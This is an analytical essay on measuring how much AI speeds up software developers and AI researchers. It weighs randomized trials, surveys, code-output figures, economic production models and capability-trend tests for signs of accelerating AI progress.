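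The bias can be large even if few tasks are missing. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take 2 hours each with or without AI, and the tenth takes 20 hours without AI but 2 with it. All ten take 38 hours without AI and 20 with it, a saving of 47%. If the developer submits only the first nine, the trial will show no effect. METR is somewhat reassured that selection seems to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, but in this example a tenth of the tasks accounts for the entire gain.

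Other problems arose after tasks were randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks assigned without AI, and one finished none of them. Others let an AI agent (a program that carries out a task on its own) run on one job while they worked on another, and then found it hard to say how long either had taken. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the method as now unreliable but maintains that recent models speed developers up materially. That judgment is plausible, but it depends more on what participants told METR than on the trial's estimates.

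The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, looked for larger effects within the same data. The speedup was 6% overall, 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the developer who seemed to gain most. This suggests that the average hides some variation, but no reanalysis of this data can measure the speedup on tasks that nobody submitted.

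METR considered several new designs. Shorter experiments at higher pay might persuade more people to comply. Assigning each person to work entirely with or entirely without AI would stop them from choosing tasks strategically, but it would put off even more volunteers and give less precise estimates. The experimenters could also choose the tasks themselves.

### Comparing two models

METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026), took the last of these routes and gave AI to everyone. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script (a program that gives an existing model further training) run faster. METR randomly assigned each of them to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speedup of about 1.8.

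In a trial that compares two AI models, nobody has to give up AI, so enthusiasts have no special reason to stay away. The trial can also use tasks that hardly anyone would attempt by hand. And it measures how much a better model adds for people who already work with a good one, which a trial against no AI can't. The strength of the core feedback loop depends on that added benefit. If each new model speeds up research by only a little more than the last, the loop is weak, even if losing AI altogether would slow researchers a lot.

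The pilot doesn't measure the total effect of AI. To estimate that, METR would have to multiply 1.8 by the gain from Opus 4.6 over some earlier model, and so on back to a time when people still worked without AI. Each of those gains would come from different tasks, so it isn't clear what their product would measure.

The 1.8 is also a ratio of times, so it doesn't mean that the Fable 5 group produced a script 1.8 times as good. If most of the possible improvement comes in the first few hours, the two groups could end the day with almost equally fast scripts. The measured time includes only people's active time, so a model that does more while its user is away would look faster by this measure.

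A US export control directive happened to allow a second comparison of models, this time on ordinary work. On June 12, 2026, three days after Fable 5 came out, the directive cut off all customers' access to it for 19 days. Most users fell back on Claude Opus 4.8. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua 2026) tracked the *pull requests*, or proposed changes to a project's code, of 297 Fable 5 users. A project *merges* a pull request when it accepts the change. Hua compared these users with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 throughout, to remove the influence of anything that affected both groups on the same days.

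Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by 1.4 percentage points (95% interval −1.4 to +4.3). Across five ordinary model upgrades in 2026, the share changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2).

The merge rate could not have risen much, because the Fable 5 users were already getting 92.7% of their pull requests merged within a week before the model existed. In a sample of about 2,000 pull requests from the study, the developer who wrote the change also merged it in 95% of cases, and the median wait was under half an hour. A merge therefore mostly shows that the developer was satisfied with the change. A developer who made the same changes in half the time would have the same merge rate.

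The number of merged pull requests per week is a better test because it has no upper limit. Developers who switched to a new model merged 2.4% more than those who didn't, with an interval from −4.9% to +10.2%. This rules out anything like a doubling in the first week. Hua did not estimate the Fable 5 suspension's effect on this outcome because there was no reliable control group. But the affected developers opened 4.8 pull requests a day before the release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 after it, so losing the model doesn't seem to have slowed them much. Even after they regained access, only 27% of their pull requests named the model.

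Hua's results and METR's 1.8 can both be right. The older model in METR's pilot was Opus 4.6, which is weaker than Opus 4.8, and the pilot's task rewarded every further improvement. Hua suspects that developers mostly give AI jobs that the older model could already do, so a better model adds little. If so, new models help most with hard problems, which people don't often give to AI yet. METR's task is closer to what AI researchers do, so its result is more relevant to takeoff, but it comes from one task in a pilot.

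### Asking people directly

Surveys are cheap and can cover people who would never join a trial. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. METR asked them about speed once and about value in three ways. One value question was how many months they would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as the previous month's. Another was how many copies of themselves, all working without AI, their team would need to hire to replace them.

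The median gain in value ranged from 1.4-fold to 2-fold across the three value questions, compared with 3-fold for speed. On one of these questions, respondents estimated their gain at 1.3-fold for March 2025 and 2-fold for March 2026, and expected 2.5-fold for March 2027.

The sample is not representative. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and people who answer a long survey about AI may have unusual views on it. The answers were fairly consistent with each other, but that doesn't show they were accurate. Two of the value questions should have produced matching answers and didn't, which suggests that people found the questions hard.

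METR also looked at seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. Two of them had public work that METR could check, and it concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR tentatively thinks this knowledge made them more accurate, though it could also have made them too cautious.

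One indirect measure of AI's value is how much people say they would give up to keep it for a month. The median answer was 29% of salary. Employers get most of the benefit of a more productive employee, so this figure is a poor guide to how much AI adds, even though it sounds roughly in line with large gains.

Anthropic has published its employees' estimates of productivity gains in *system cards*, the documents that describe how a company tested a new model. For Claude Opus 4.6, the estimates ranged from 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152% and a median of 100%. By METR's count, the surveys for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 each had fewer than 20 respondents, and in a sample that small, a single answer of 700% adds at least 36 percentage points to the mean. The median is less sensitive to extreme answers, but it doesn't correct an error that most respondents share. A later survey, for Claude Mythos,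 polled 130 people on the company's chat system.

In February 2026, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research, and cited another of its surveys, on how staff used Opus 4.6. METR reviewed the argument and objected to the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and question framing. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no." METR concluded that the survey was little evidence either way. It agreed that the risk was very low, but on other grounds, including its own tests of the model.

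METR would prefer larger surveys that ask about value, and would rather survey managers or productivity researchers than the people doing the work. It suspects that Anthropic's staff have instead been estimating how long their current tasks would take without AI.

### Speed and value

Economists have a similar problem when they measure the cost of living. When the price of chicken falls, people buy more chicken and less beef, and the measured saving depends on whether the statistician prices the old basket (*Laspeyres* weights) or the new one (*Paasche* weights). For a worker with AI, the prices are the hours each task takes.

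Suppose a researcher spends a 40-hour week writing 20 scripts and 20 pages of documentation, each of which takes an hour. AI then cuts the time per script to 15 minutes but doesn't speed up documentation. Because scripts now take less time, the researcher shifts toward them and writes 128 scripts (32 hours) and 8 pages (8 hours) a week.

With AI, the old week's work would take 5 hours for the scripts and 20 for the pages, or 25 in total, so the researcher is 40/25 = 1.6 times as fast on the old tasks. The new week's work would have taken 128 + 8 = 136 hours without AI, so the researcher is 136/40 = 3.4 times as fast on the new tasks.

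The gain in *value* from the old week to the new one depends on how well extra scripts make up for missing documentation. Suppose the value of $s$ scripts and $n$ pages is $(\sqrt{s} + \sqrt{n})^2$. Under this formula, each week was the best available at the time, and the new week is worth 200, 2.5 times the old week's 80.

| Question | Calculation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster could I do my old tasks? (Laspeyres) | 40 / 25 | 1.6 |
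| How much more value do I produce? | 200 / 80 | 2.5 |
| How much longer would today's tasks take without AI? (Paasche) | 136 / 40 | 3.4 |

Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, show that the order in the table holds more generally. The gain in value can't be below the gain on old tasks, because the researcher could have done 1.6 times as much of the old mix. This assumes that twice the work in the same proportions is worth twice as much. The gain in value can't be above the gain on new tasks, because with 136 hours and no AI, the researcher could have produced the new week's work or something better. If each script were useless without a page of documentation, the researcher would write one page per script, and all three gains would be 1.6.

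The gap is widest for what Cunningham and Whitfill call "Cadillac tasks," where the gain on new tasks greatly exceeds the gain in value. In an example from METR's survey report, an academic starts spending a tenth of the week on small websites that would take 30 times as long by hand. Even if AI doesn't speed up the other nine-tenths of the work, today's tasks would take 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 times as long without it. Nobody would have built the websites by hand, though, and they may be worth very little.

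This is probably part of why the survey's median for speed was 3 and its medians for value were 2 or less. METR had expected a wider gap. The same caution applies to METR's transcript estimates, which cover only tasks that staff chose to give to AI.

Estimates based on old tasks can also be too high. METR (2026) discusses a calculation by Tamkin and McCrory, who matched conversations with Claude to a standard list of occupational tasks. They found that Claude cut the time for a task by 80%, which makes it five times as fast. Under an elasticity of substitution of 1, this implies an output gain of around 17%, or roughly $0.11 \times \ln 5$, where 0.11 is the affected share of work. METR thinks this is more likely an overestimate, although it should be a lower bound given that the list describes work as it was before AI. The calculation applies the speedup on requests people brought to Claude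 to whole groups of tasks, including ones where people had good reason not to ask.

The ordering in the table also assumes that people put their time where it is most valuable. That assumption can fail, since the developers in the 2025 trial kept using tools that slowed them down. They also drew up their task lists knowing that AI would be available for about half of the items, so METR thinks the tasks probably fell between the baskets they would have chosen with AI and without it.

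### One effect, for one group, at one date

| Study | People and work | Comparison | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | 16 developers, their own tasks | AI or no AI | Early 2025 | 19% more time |
| METR, second trial | 57 developers, their own tasks | AI or no AI | From August 2025 | 18% less time (returning), 4% less (new) |
| METR, survey | 349 technical workers, all their work | Respondents' guess about work without AI | Early 2026 | 1.4 to 2 times the value, 3 times the speed |
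| Hua | 297 developers, public pull requests | Fable 5 or mostly Opus 4.8 | Mid-2026 | 1.4 points more merged |
| METR, pilot | One script to speed up | Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 | Published November 2026 | 1.8 times as fast |

The estimates in the last column run from a slowdown to a near doubling, but they can't be read as a trend because the people, the work, the comparison and the quantity being estimated all change from row to row. Ten developers took part in both trials, which is the closest these studies come to a repeated measurement, but in the second trial they had new tasks, lower pay and more reason to hold tasks back. AI tools surely improved over this period, but these studies can't show how much that raised productivity.

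Results from the wider literature are also hard to combine. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, counted 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes in research on AI coding assistants, while a typical study used five. They conclude that the assistants can help, but that the evidence doesn't support any simple claim that holds in every context.

Each trial identifies the effect of a particular set of tools on particular people and tasks at one date. Takeoff models need the labor uplift for all of a company's researchers. Inferring that uplift from a trial, or from code output as METR does, requires assumptions about how much of research consists of tasks like these. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addresses the separate question of whether a whole company's research has accelerated. In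 all of these studies, a person did the work with AI's help, so none of them measured research that AI does alone.

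## How much does faster work speed up research?

In METR's pilot, the people with the newer model improved their script 1.8 times as fast as the others. If tasks like this fill 20 hours of a researcher's 40-hour week and nothing else changes, those 20 hours shrink to about 11. The week's work then takes about 31 hours, so the researcher is only about 1.3 times as fast overall.

### Amdahl's law

This calculation follows Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much faster a program runs when only part of it speeds up. If a share $f$ of the work becomes $g$ times as fast, the whole speeds up by a factor of

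$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/g}.$$

If AI does that share of the work instantly, $f/g$ is zero and the speedup is $1/(1-f)$. That is 2 when $f = 0.5$, 10 when $f = 0.9$, and 100 when $f = 0.99$.

If AI takes no time to do the work it automates, automating the first 50 hours of a 100-hour project only doubles the speed. Once AI does 90 of the hours, automating another nine cuts the project from ten hours to one. Making AI faster at work it already does achieves much less. If AI does the 90 hours of work ten times as fast as a person, the project takes 19 hours. At a thousand times as fast, it takes 10.1 hours, and it can never take less than ten because people still do the remaining work.

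When AI does nearly all the work, the speedup depends on the small share left to people, which is hard to measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes setting the direction of research as a single-digit percentage of the work. If people had to do only that part, the maximum speedup would be 11x at 9% of the work and 50x at 2%. Automation can also create new work for people. If AI frees 90 hours of a 100-hour project but people need five hours to review what it did, the speedup is 6.7x instead of 10x. Anthropic reports that human code review became a bottleneck as the company produced more code.

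Amdahl's law assumes that researchers keep doing the same tasks in the same proportions, as in the Leontief function. But researchers who can code faster will probably write more code. The law therefore gives the speedup on their old mix of tasks, which is a lower bound on the gain in value if they use their time well.

### Eight times as much code

Engineers at Anthropic merged about the same number of lines of code per day from 2021 to 2024. The number per engineer began to rise in 2025, when Claude became able to run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, it was eight times the 2024 level. Anthropic's article also gives the baseline as 2021–2025, which would include the start of the rise. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged code. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity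 gain" because it measures quantity, not quality.

Engineers could merge eight times as much code by coding eight times as fast for the same hours, or four times as fast for twice the hours. The eightfold figure therefore isn't a measure of coding speedup and can't be used directly in Amdahl's law.

The claim that each researcher's effective output has more than doubled comes from Thomas Kwa of METR, who calculated in July 2026 what the eightfold figure implies for labor uplift. This is Kwa's own opinion, and others at METR disagree. An uplift of 2 here means that AI is as useful as having every researcher do everything twice as fast, including meetings and thinking.

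Kwa assumes that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one, that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and that AI doesn't help with the other half. Kwa also assumes that researchers always divide their time in the way that produces the most research. If $M$ is the increase in code output, $\beta$ is the share of time that went to coding before AI, and research is a Cobb-Douglas function of code and other work, then the labor uplift is

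$$U = M^{\beta} = 8^{0.5} \approx 2.83.$$

With this function, researchers spend half their time on code however fast coding gets, so coding speed and code output both rise eightfold.

The assumption that coding took half of researchers' time before AI is a rough guess, based on what seemed reasonable to the people Kwa asked, and the conclusion depends heavily on it. The uplift is exactly 2 if coding took a third of their time, lower if it took less, and 4.3 if it took 70%.

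### Extra code as evidence about substitution

The amount of extra code people write is a clue to how useful extra code is. The researcher whose scripts took a quarter as long with AI wrote 6.4 times as many when scripts could partly make up for missing documentation. If every script had needed its own page of documentation, the researcher would have written only 1.6 times as many. An observer who knew the speedup could tell the two cases apart by counting scripts.

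Kwa doesn't know the speedup, but the eightfold figure still limits which combinations of speedup and substitution are possible. With a CES function, if $g$ is the speedup per hour of coding and $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution between code and other work, then

$$U = \left[\beta g^{\sigma-1} + (1-\beta)\right]^{1/(\sigma-1)} \quad \text{and} \quad M = \frac{g^{\sigma}}{U^{\sigma-1}}.$$

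For each value of $\sigma$, setting $M = 8$ determines the other two numbers. The table gives Kwa's time shares as hours in a 40-hour week.

| σ | Speedup per hour of coding | Hours spent coding per week | Labor uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 1.4 | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 7 | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 20 | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 33 | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 38 | 3.07 |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers would respond to faster coding by spending less time on it. They could then have produced eight times as much code only if coding had become enormously faster, which would also have freed nearly all of their coding time for other work. If code is a good substitute, they would code nearly all week, and a much smaller speedup would produce the same eightfold increase. The uplift to research is similar in both cases.

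The Leontief function isn't in the table because it can't produce an eightfold rise. If code and other work have to grow together, and other work used to take half the week, then the output of both could only double even if coding took no time. For an eightfold rise, researchers would need to have spent at least seven-eighths of their time coding before AI. Kwa also thinks we can reasonably rule out values of $\sigma$ below 0.5, because Anthropic's researchers probably spend more than 17% of their time on code and are probably less than 23 times as fast at it.

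The uplift in the table barely changes with $\sigma$, but this is a coincidence. When $\sigma$ is close to 1,

$$\ln U \approx \beta \ln M + \beta(1-\beta)\left[\frac{(\ln M)^2}{2} - \ln M\right](\sigma - 1).$$

The term in square brackets is zero when $M = e^2 \approx 7.4$, which is close to 8. For much larger increases in code, $\sigma$ matters a lot. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic's amended share prospectus put daily code per engineer in the third quarter of 2026 at more than 45 times the 2024 average. With $M = 45$, the same equations give an uplift of 3.7 when $\sigma = 0.5$, 6.7 when $\sigma = 1$ and 12.2 when $\sigma = 2$. The two counts may not cover the same code, since a rise from 8 to 45 in one quarter is far steeper than the earlier trend. If they do cover the same code, the amount of code is no longer enough to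 determine the uplift, even if every line is as good as before.

### Longer code and less valuable code

AI may write more lines of code than a person would for the same task. In METR's early 2025 trial, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI, and their pull requests added 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines when AI was allowed. Dividing by 1.83, Kwa's rough central estimate, would reduce the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold and the Cobb-Douglas uplift to about 2.1.

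Kwa doubts that wordier code explains more than about half of the eightfold figure. Output per person was 2.5 times the baseline in the last quarter of 2025, when AI was already writing most of the code. It then rose to 5.8 times and 8 times over the next two quarters, and the newer models do not seem much wordier to Kwa than the earlier ones. The argument is reasonable but informal. Kwa concedes that researchers who produce code much faster may stop reading it, so it could grow longer without anyone noticing.

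AI probably also speeds up writing unimportant code more than writing important code. Kwa models this by splitting code into low-stakes and high-stakes parts that are hard to substitute for each other ($\sigma = 0.5$), and assuming that the speedup for high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup for low-stakes code. If researchers originally split their coding time equally between the two, an eightfold rise in total lines means that low-stakes code rose about twelvefold and high-stakes code about fourfold. The total value of the code then rises about sixfold, and the uplift is 2.49. Kwa gets 2.33 to 2.66 as the low-stakes share falls from 90% to 30%. If the 1.83 correction for wordiness also applies, the range is 1.84 to 2.08.

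Code for Cadillac tasks, which people try only because AI has made code quick to produce, is a harder problem. Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool to draw the dependencies between a project's tasks and redoing a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. In the CES function, each additional unit of code already adds less value, so Kwa would apply a further discount only if people write more of this code than the function predicts.

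Kwa also suggests a minimum value for such code. AI makes most people less than 25 times as fast at writing it, and they choose to write it instead of coding something important by hand. An amount that would take an hour to write without AI should therefore be worth at least 1/25 as much as an hour of important code. If five of every eight lines were worth only this very low minimum, useful code output would have risen only 3.2-fold, and the Cobb-Douglas uplift would be 1.8.

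The count does exclude most throwaway scripts, because it covers only merged code. That seems to matter. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, an earlier estimate from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, put AI's share at about 50% of merged code, and probably closer to 90% of all code that was at all useful, including scripts that people run once. But code can be merged without contributing to research. Some of Anthropic's code is for its products, and if AI mostly sped up work on those, the uplift for researchers would be smaller.

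### How researchers spend their time

Kwa uses the eightfold rise in code to infer how easily code can replace other research work, but this works only if researchers spend their time where it produces the most research. They might instead write a lot of code because coding with AI is fun. The developers in METR's 2025 trial kept choosing tools that slowed them down, though Kwa attributes this partly to inexperience, which Anthropic's staff don't share. Anthropic says it doesn't reward people for the number of lines they write, so they have no direct incentive to inflate the count. Still, someone who is confident that code can't easily replace other research work could conclude from the same rise that researchers are spending too much time on code. Records of their hours would show whether they code more than before, but not whether the extra coding was worthwhile.

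Some of the best evidence for this skeptical reading comes from outside Anthropic. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. For developers who adopted autocomplete, then agents that work alongside them, then agents that work alone, the estimated total effects were:

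| Output | Multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to human bottlenecks. Their model treats software production as a series of stages, each combining the previous stage's output with human effort, and the estimates imply an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two. They also found that across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps had risen overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four.

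In Kwa's equations, a $\sigma$ of 0.25 still gives an uplift of about 2.5, but only if coding is about 270 times as fast as before and researchers spend only 35 minutes a week on it, which is very hard to believe. If substitution is as weak at Anthropic as on GitHub, it is more likely that much of the extra code is less valuable than the old code, and then the uplift could easily be below 2.

The GitHub result isn't conclusive, because its elasticity is between successive stages of making software, while Kwa's is between code and all other research work. Research code can also be useful without being released, since a researcher may need it only to run an experiment. And a count of releases doesn't measure how much each one contains. Still, the study is a strong reason not to take a count of lines of code at face value.

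Nate Rush, who co-authored METR's 2025 trial, agrees with Kwa that an uplift of 2 is plausible but thinks Kwa relies too much on a single metric. Rush suggests that AI might write 1.5 times as many lines as necessary, and that discounting very low-value code might halve what is left. Useful code output would then have risen about 2.7-fold, giving a Cobb-Douglas uplift of 1.6. Kwa replies that the uplift would be below 2 only if these effects were very large and AI helped little outside coding. If AI made the rest of research just 1.3 times as fast, the original uplift of 2.83 would become 3.22. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5. Neither 1.6 nor 2.5 can be ruled out, since Rush's corrections are well within the range of the evidence on wordiness and low-value code.

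### From researchers to research

Knowing the labor uplift isn't enough to calculate the research speedup, because research also depends on experiment compute. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that the speed of AI research is proportional to $L^{0.55}E^{0.45}$, where $L$ is labor uplift and $E$ is experiment compute. By this formula, a labor uplift of 2.83 would make research 1.77 times as fast if compute stayed fixed.

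AI progress as a whole speeds up by less than algorithmic progress does. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one-third to more training compute, which faster researchers don't supply. On that split, a labor uplift of 2.83 makes AI progress about 1.5 times as fast, and doubling its speed takes an uplift of about 5.3. Greenblatt understands the AI Futures Project's model to require about 8 for a doubling. Anthropic said that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed. That would be about 40 if the observed uplift was the fourfold gain in output that its staff reported in a March 2026 survey. Greenblatt is very skeptical of a requirement that high and also doubts the fourfold gain. In April 2026, Greenblatt guessed, with low confidence, that labor uplift at Anthropic was 1.55.

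Anthropic also said in April that AI had not come close to doubling the pace of its progress. Kwa's estimate of an uplift above 2 is consistent with this because it refers to researchers, not AI progress.

The assumptions matter just as much if we start from a coding speedup, which a trial might measure. Suppose a perfect trial found that AI makes researchers eight times as fast at coding, which used to take half their time. The last three columns of the table show the resulting speed of research, with experiment compute fixed, for three exponents on labor that Greenblatt considers at least somewhat plausible.

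| σ between code and other work | Labor uplift | Research speed, exponent 0.3 | Exponent 0.55 | Exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Amdahl's law) | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 2.9 |

An eightfold coding speedup makes research 1.2 to 2.9 times as fast, depending on the row and column of the table. Repeating the trial with more people would make the eightfold estimate more precise, but it wouldn't show which row or column to use. Anyone who reports that AI makes research eight times as fast is also making a choice, by assuming that researchers do nothing but code and never wait for a computer.

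## Do capability trends show an acceleration?

If AI is already speeding up AI research, capabilities should eventually rise faster than they used to. Unlike estimates of labor uplift, capability trends don't require us to guess how people would have worked without AI. But they reflect everything that drives progress, including more chips and human ideas, so an acceleration wouldn't by itself show that AI caused it.

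### Epoch AI's test

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration in four measures up to April 2026: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a coding test that gives models five attempts and no outside tools.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was one straight line, which means constant progress. Another used separate lines for *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering, and for all other models. A third was a line that could bend once. The other five could curve upward, and the most extreme was a hyperbola, which goes to infinity at a finite date.

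A more flexible curve will usually fit past data better even if it predicts badly. Epoch AI therefore compared the curves by *expanding-window cross-validation*, which works like this:

1. Fit every curve to the data up to an early cutoff (June 2024 for the ECI).
2. Use each curve to predict the scores of models from the next six months, and record its error.
3. Move the cutoff forward by one model, refit the curves and predict again.
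4. When the data run out, average each curve's errors. The lowest average wins.
5. Leave out one model at a time and repeat the ranking. Any curve that beats the winner in at least 5% of these reruns joins the set of best performers.

Suppose a score is 100, 102 and 104 in three successive half-years, then 109 and 114 in the next two. A straight line fitted to the first three scores predicts 106 for the fourth, which is 3 too low. A line that can bend makes the same prediction, because the first three scores show no bend. Refitted to four scores, the straight line predicts 111 for the fifth, again 3 too low. The bending line now bends at the third score and correctly predicts 114. Over the two predictions, its average error is 1.5, compared with 3 for the straight line.

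Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across those three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models made a one-off jump, then improved two to three times as fast as other models. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. Epoch AI suggests this is because companies haven't aimed their recent training at such a restrictive setting. It also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

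I take the acceleration to be real, though the three measures are weaker evidence than three independent confirmations would be.

All of these measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies can train models intensively. Cross-validation also can't correct for hindsight in the list of curves. Epoch AI chose the list after reasoning models had become important, and a forecaster in June 2024 is unlikely to have thought of giving those models their own line. The test also couldn't determine which kind of acceleration this was, because several upward curves predicted about equally well on each measure.

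*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found a similar change by another method. Its capability score rose by 0.352 a year before April 2024 and by 0.689 a year afterward. The later rate is 1.95 times the earlier one, just short of the paper's twofold threshold for detecting an acceleration.

The ECI shows no second acceleration after that one. According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The rate was 14.8 points a year between o1-mini (September 2024) and GPT-5 (August 2025), and 14.9 between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026). Because of the uncertainty in Fable 5's score alone, the later rate could be anywhere from 11 to 19, so the data can't rule out a modest speedup.

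The frontier, meaning the highest score at any time, can also switch from one company to another. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so the frontier is not moving at four times its old pace.

### The shrinking doubling time

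METR first estimated, in March 2025, that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, it enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and remeasured 14 models (METR 2026). The doubling time for the whole period stayed at 196 days, but it was 131 days (interval 107 to 161) for models since 2023 and 89 days, with no published interval, for models since 2024.

Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of starting year. The last two columns below start from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 5 hours and 20 minutes in November 2025.

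| Models in the trend | Doubling time | Growth per year | Implied horizon, February 5, 2026 | Implied horizon, end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6x | 6.9 hours | 22 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9x | 7.8 hours | 45 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17x | 9.4 hours | about 120 hours |

Part of the change came from the new set of tasks. On the old set, the doubling time since 2023 had been 165 days. With the new set, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks are better but probably measure a slightly different trend.

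The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Steady progress would look like a burst while models were crossing the 2-to-30-minute range, as they did between GPT-4 in March 2023 (about 3.5 minutes) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 (60 minutes). But over the next nine months the horizon rose from 60 minutes to 320, doubling every 3.7 months, and those tasks were outside that range, so the uneven scale can't fully explain the apparent acceleration.

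METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that time horizons doubled every two to six months in science questions, mathematics contests and software, so software isn't unusual among these subjects. Answers in all three are easy to check.

The measurements become less reliable as models improve. When a model passes nearly every task, there are few failures from which to estimate the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the model solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than 8 hours at least some of the time. Human times for long tasks are also uncertain, since METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more and estimated the rest.

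METR responded by building harder tests, and published results from them in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new tasks include much longer and more open-ended ones, and that models did worse where the work needed judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Very long tasks raise a further problem because people can usually split a month's work into shorter pieces. Cotra doubts that the time horizon still means much at that length.

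### OpenAI's pretraining loss

The most dramatic acceleration is in *pretraining loss*, a measure that doesn't involve tasks. In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, companies train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) defines it as the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to each correct token. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and one that always gives it a probability of one quarter has a loss of 1.39.

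On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which reports the company's pretraining loss since GPT-3.5, measured on OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a line with one bend to the data. In their fit, loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown, because under them each further increase in compute yields a smaller improvement.

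Cotra and Denain sensibly left one unreleased OpenAI model out of the fit. Released models appear on the chart months after their training, so including an unreleased one would make progress look faster.

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses two doubts about the data. The set of test code is small, and between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if the published figures don't correct for this change, the first line could be too flat. Correcting it would reduce the factor of seven, but the change wouldn't explain the fall in 2026. Raschka would also like to see loss plotted against training compute, because without that we can't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of larger training runs.

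Loss is a poor measure of capability in any case. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for successful answers. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan (2026) stresses that loss doesn't capture this stage at all.

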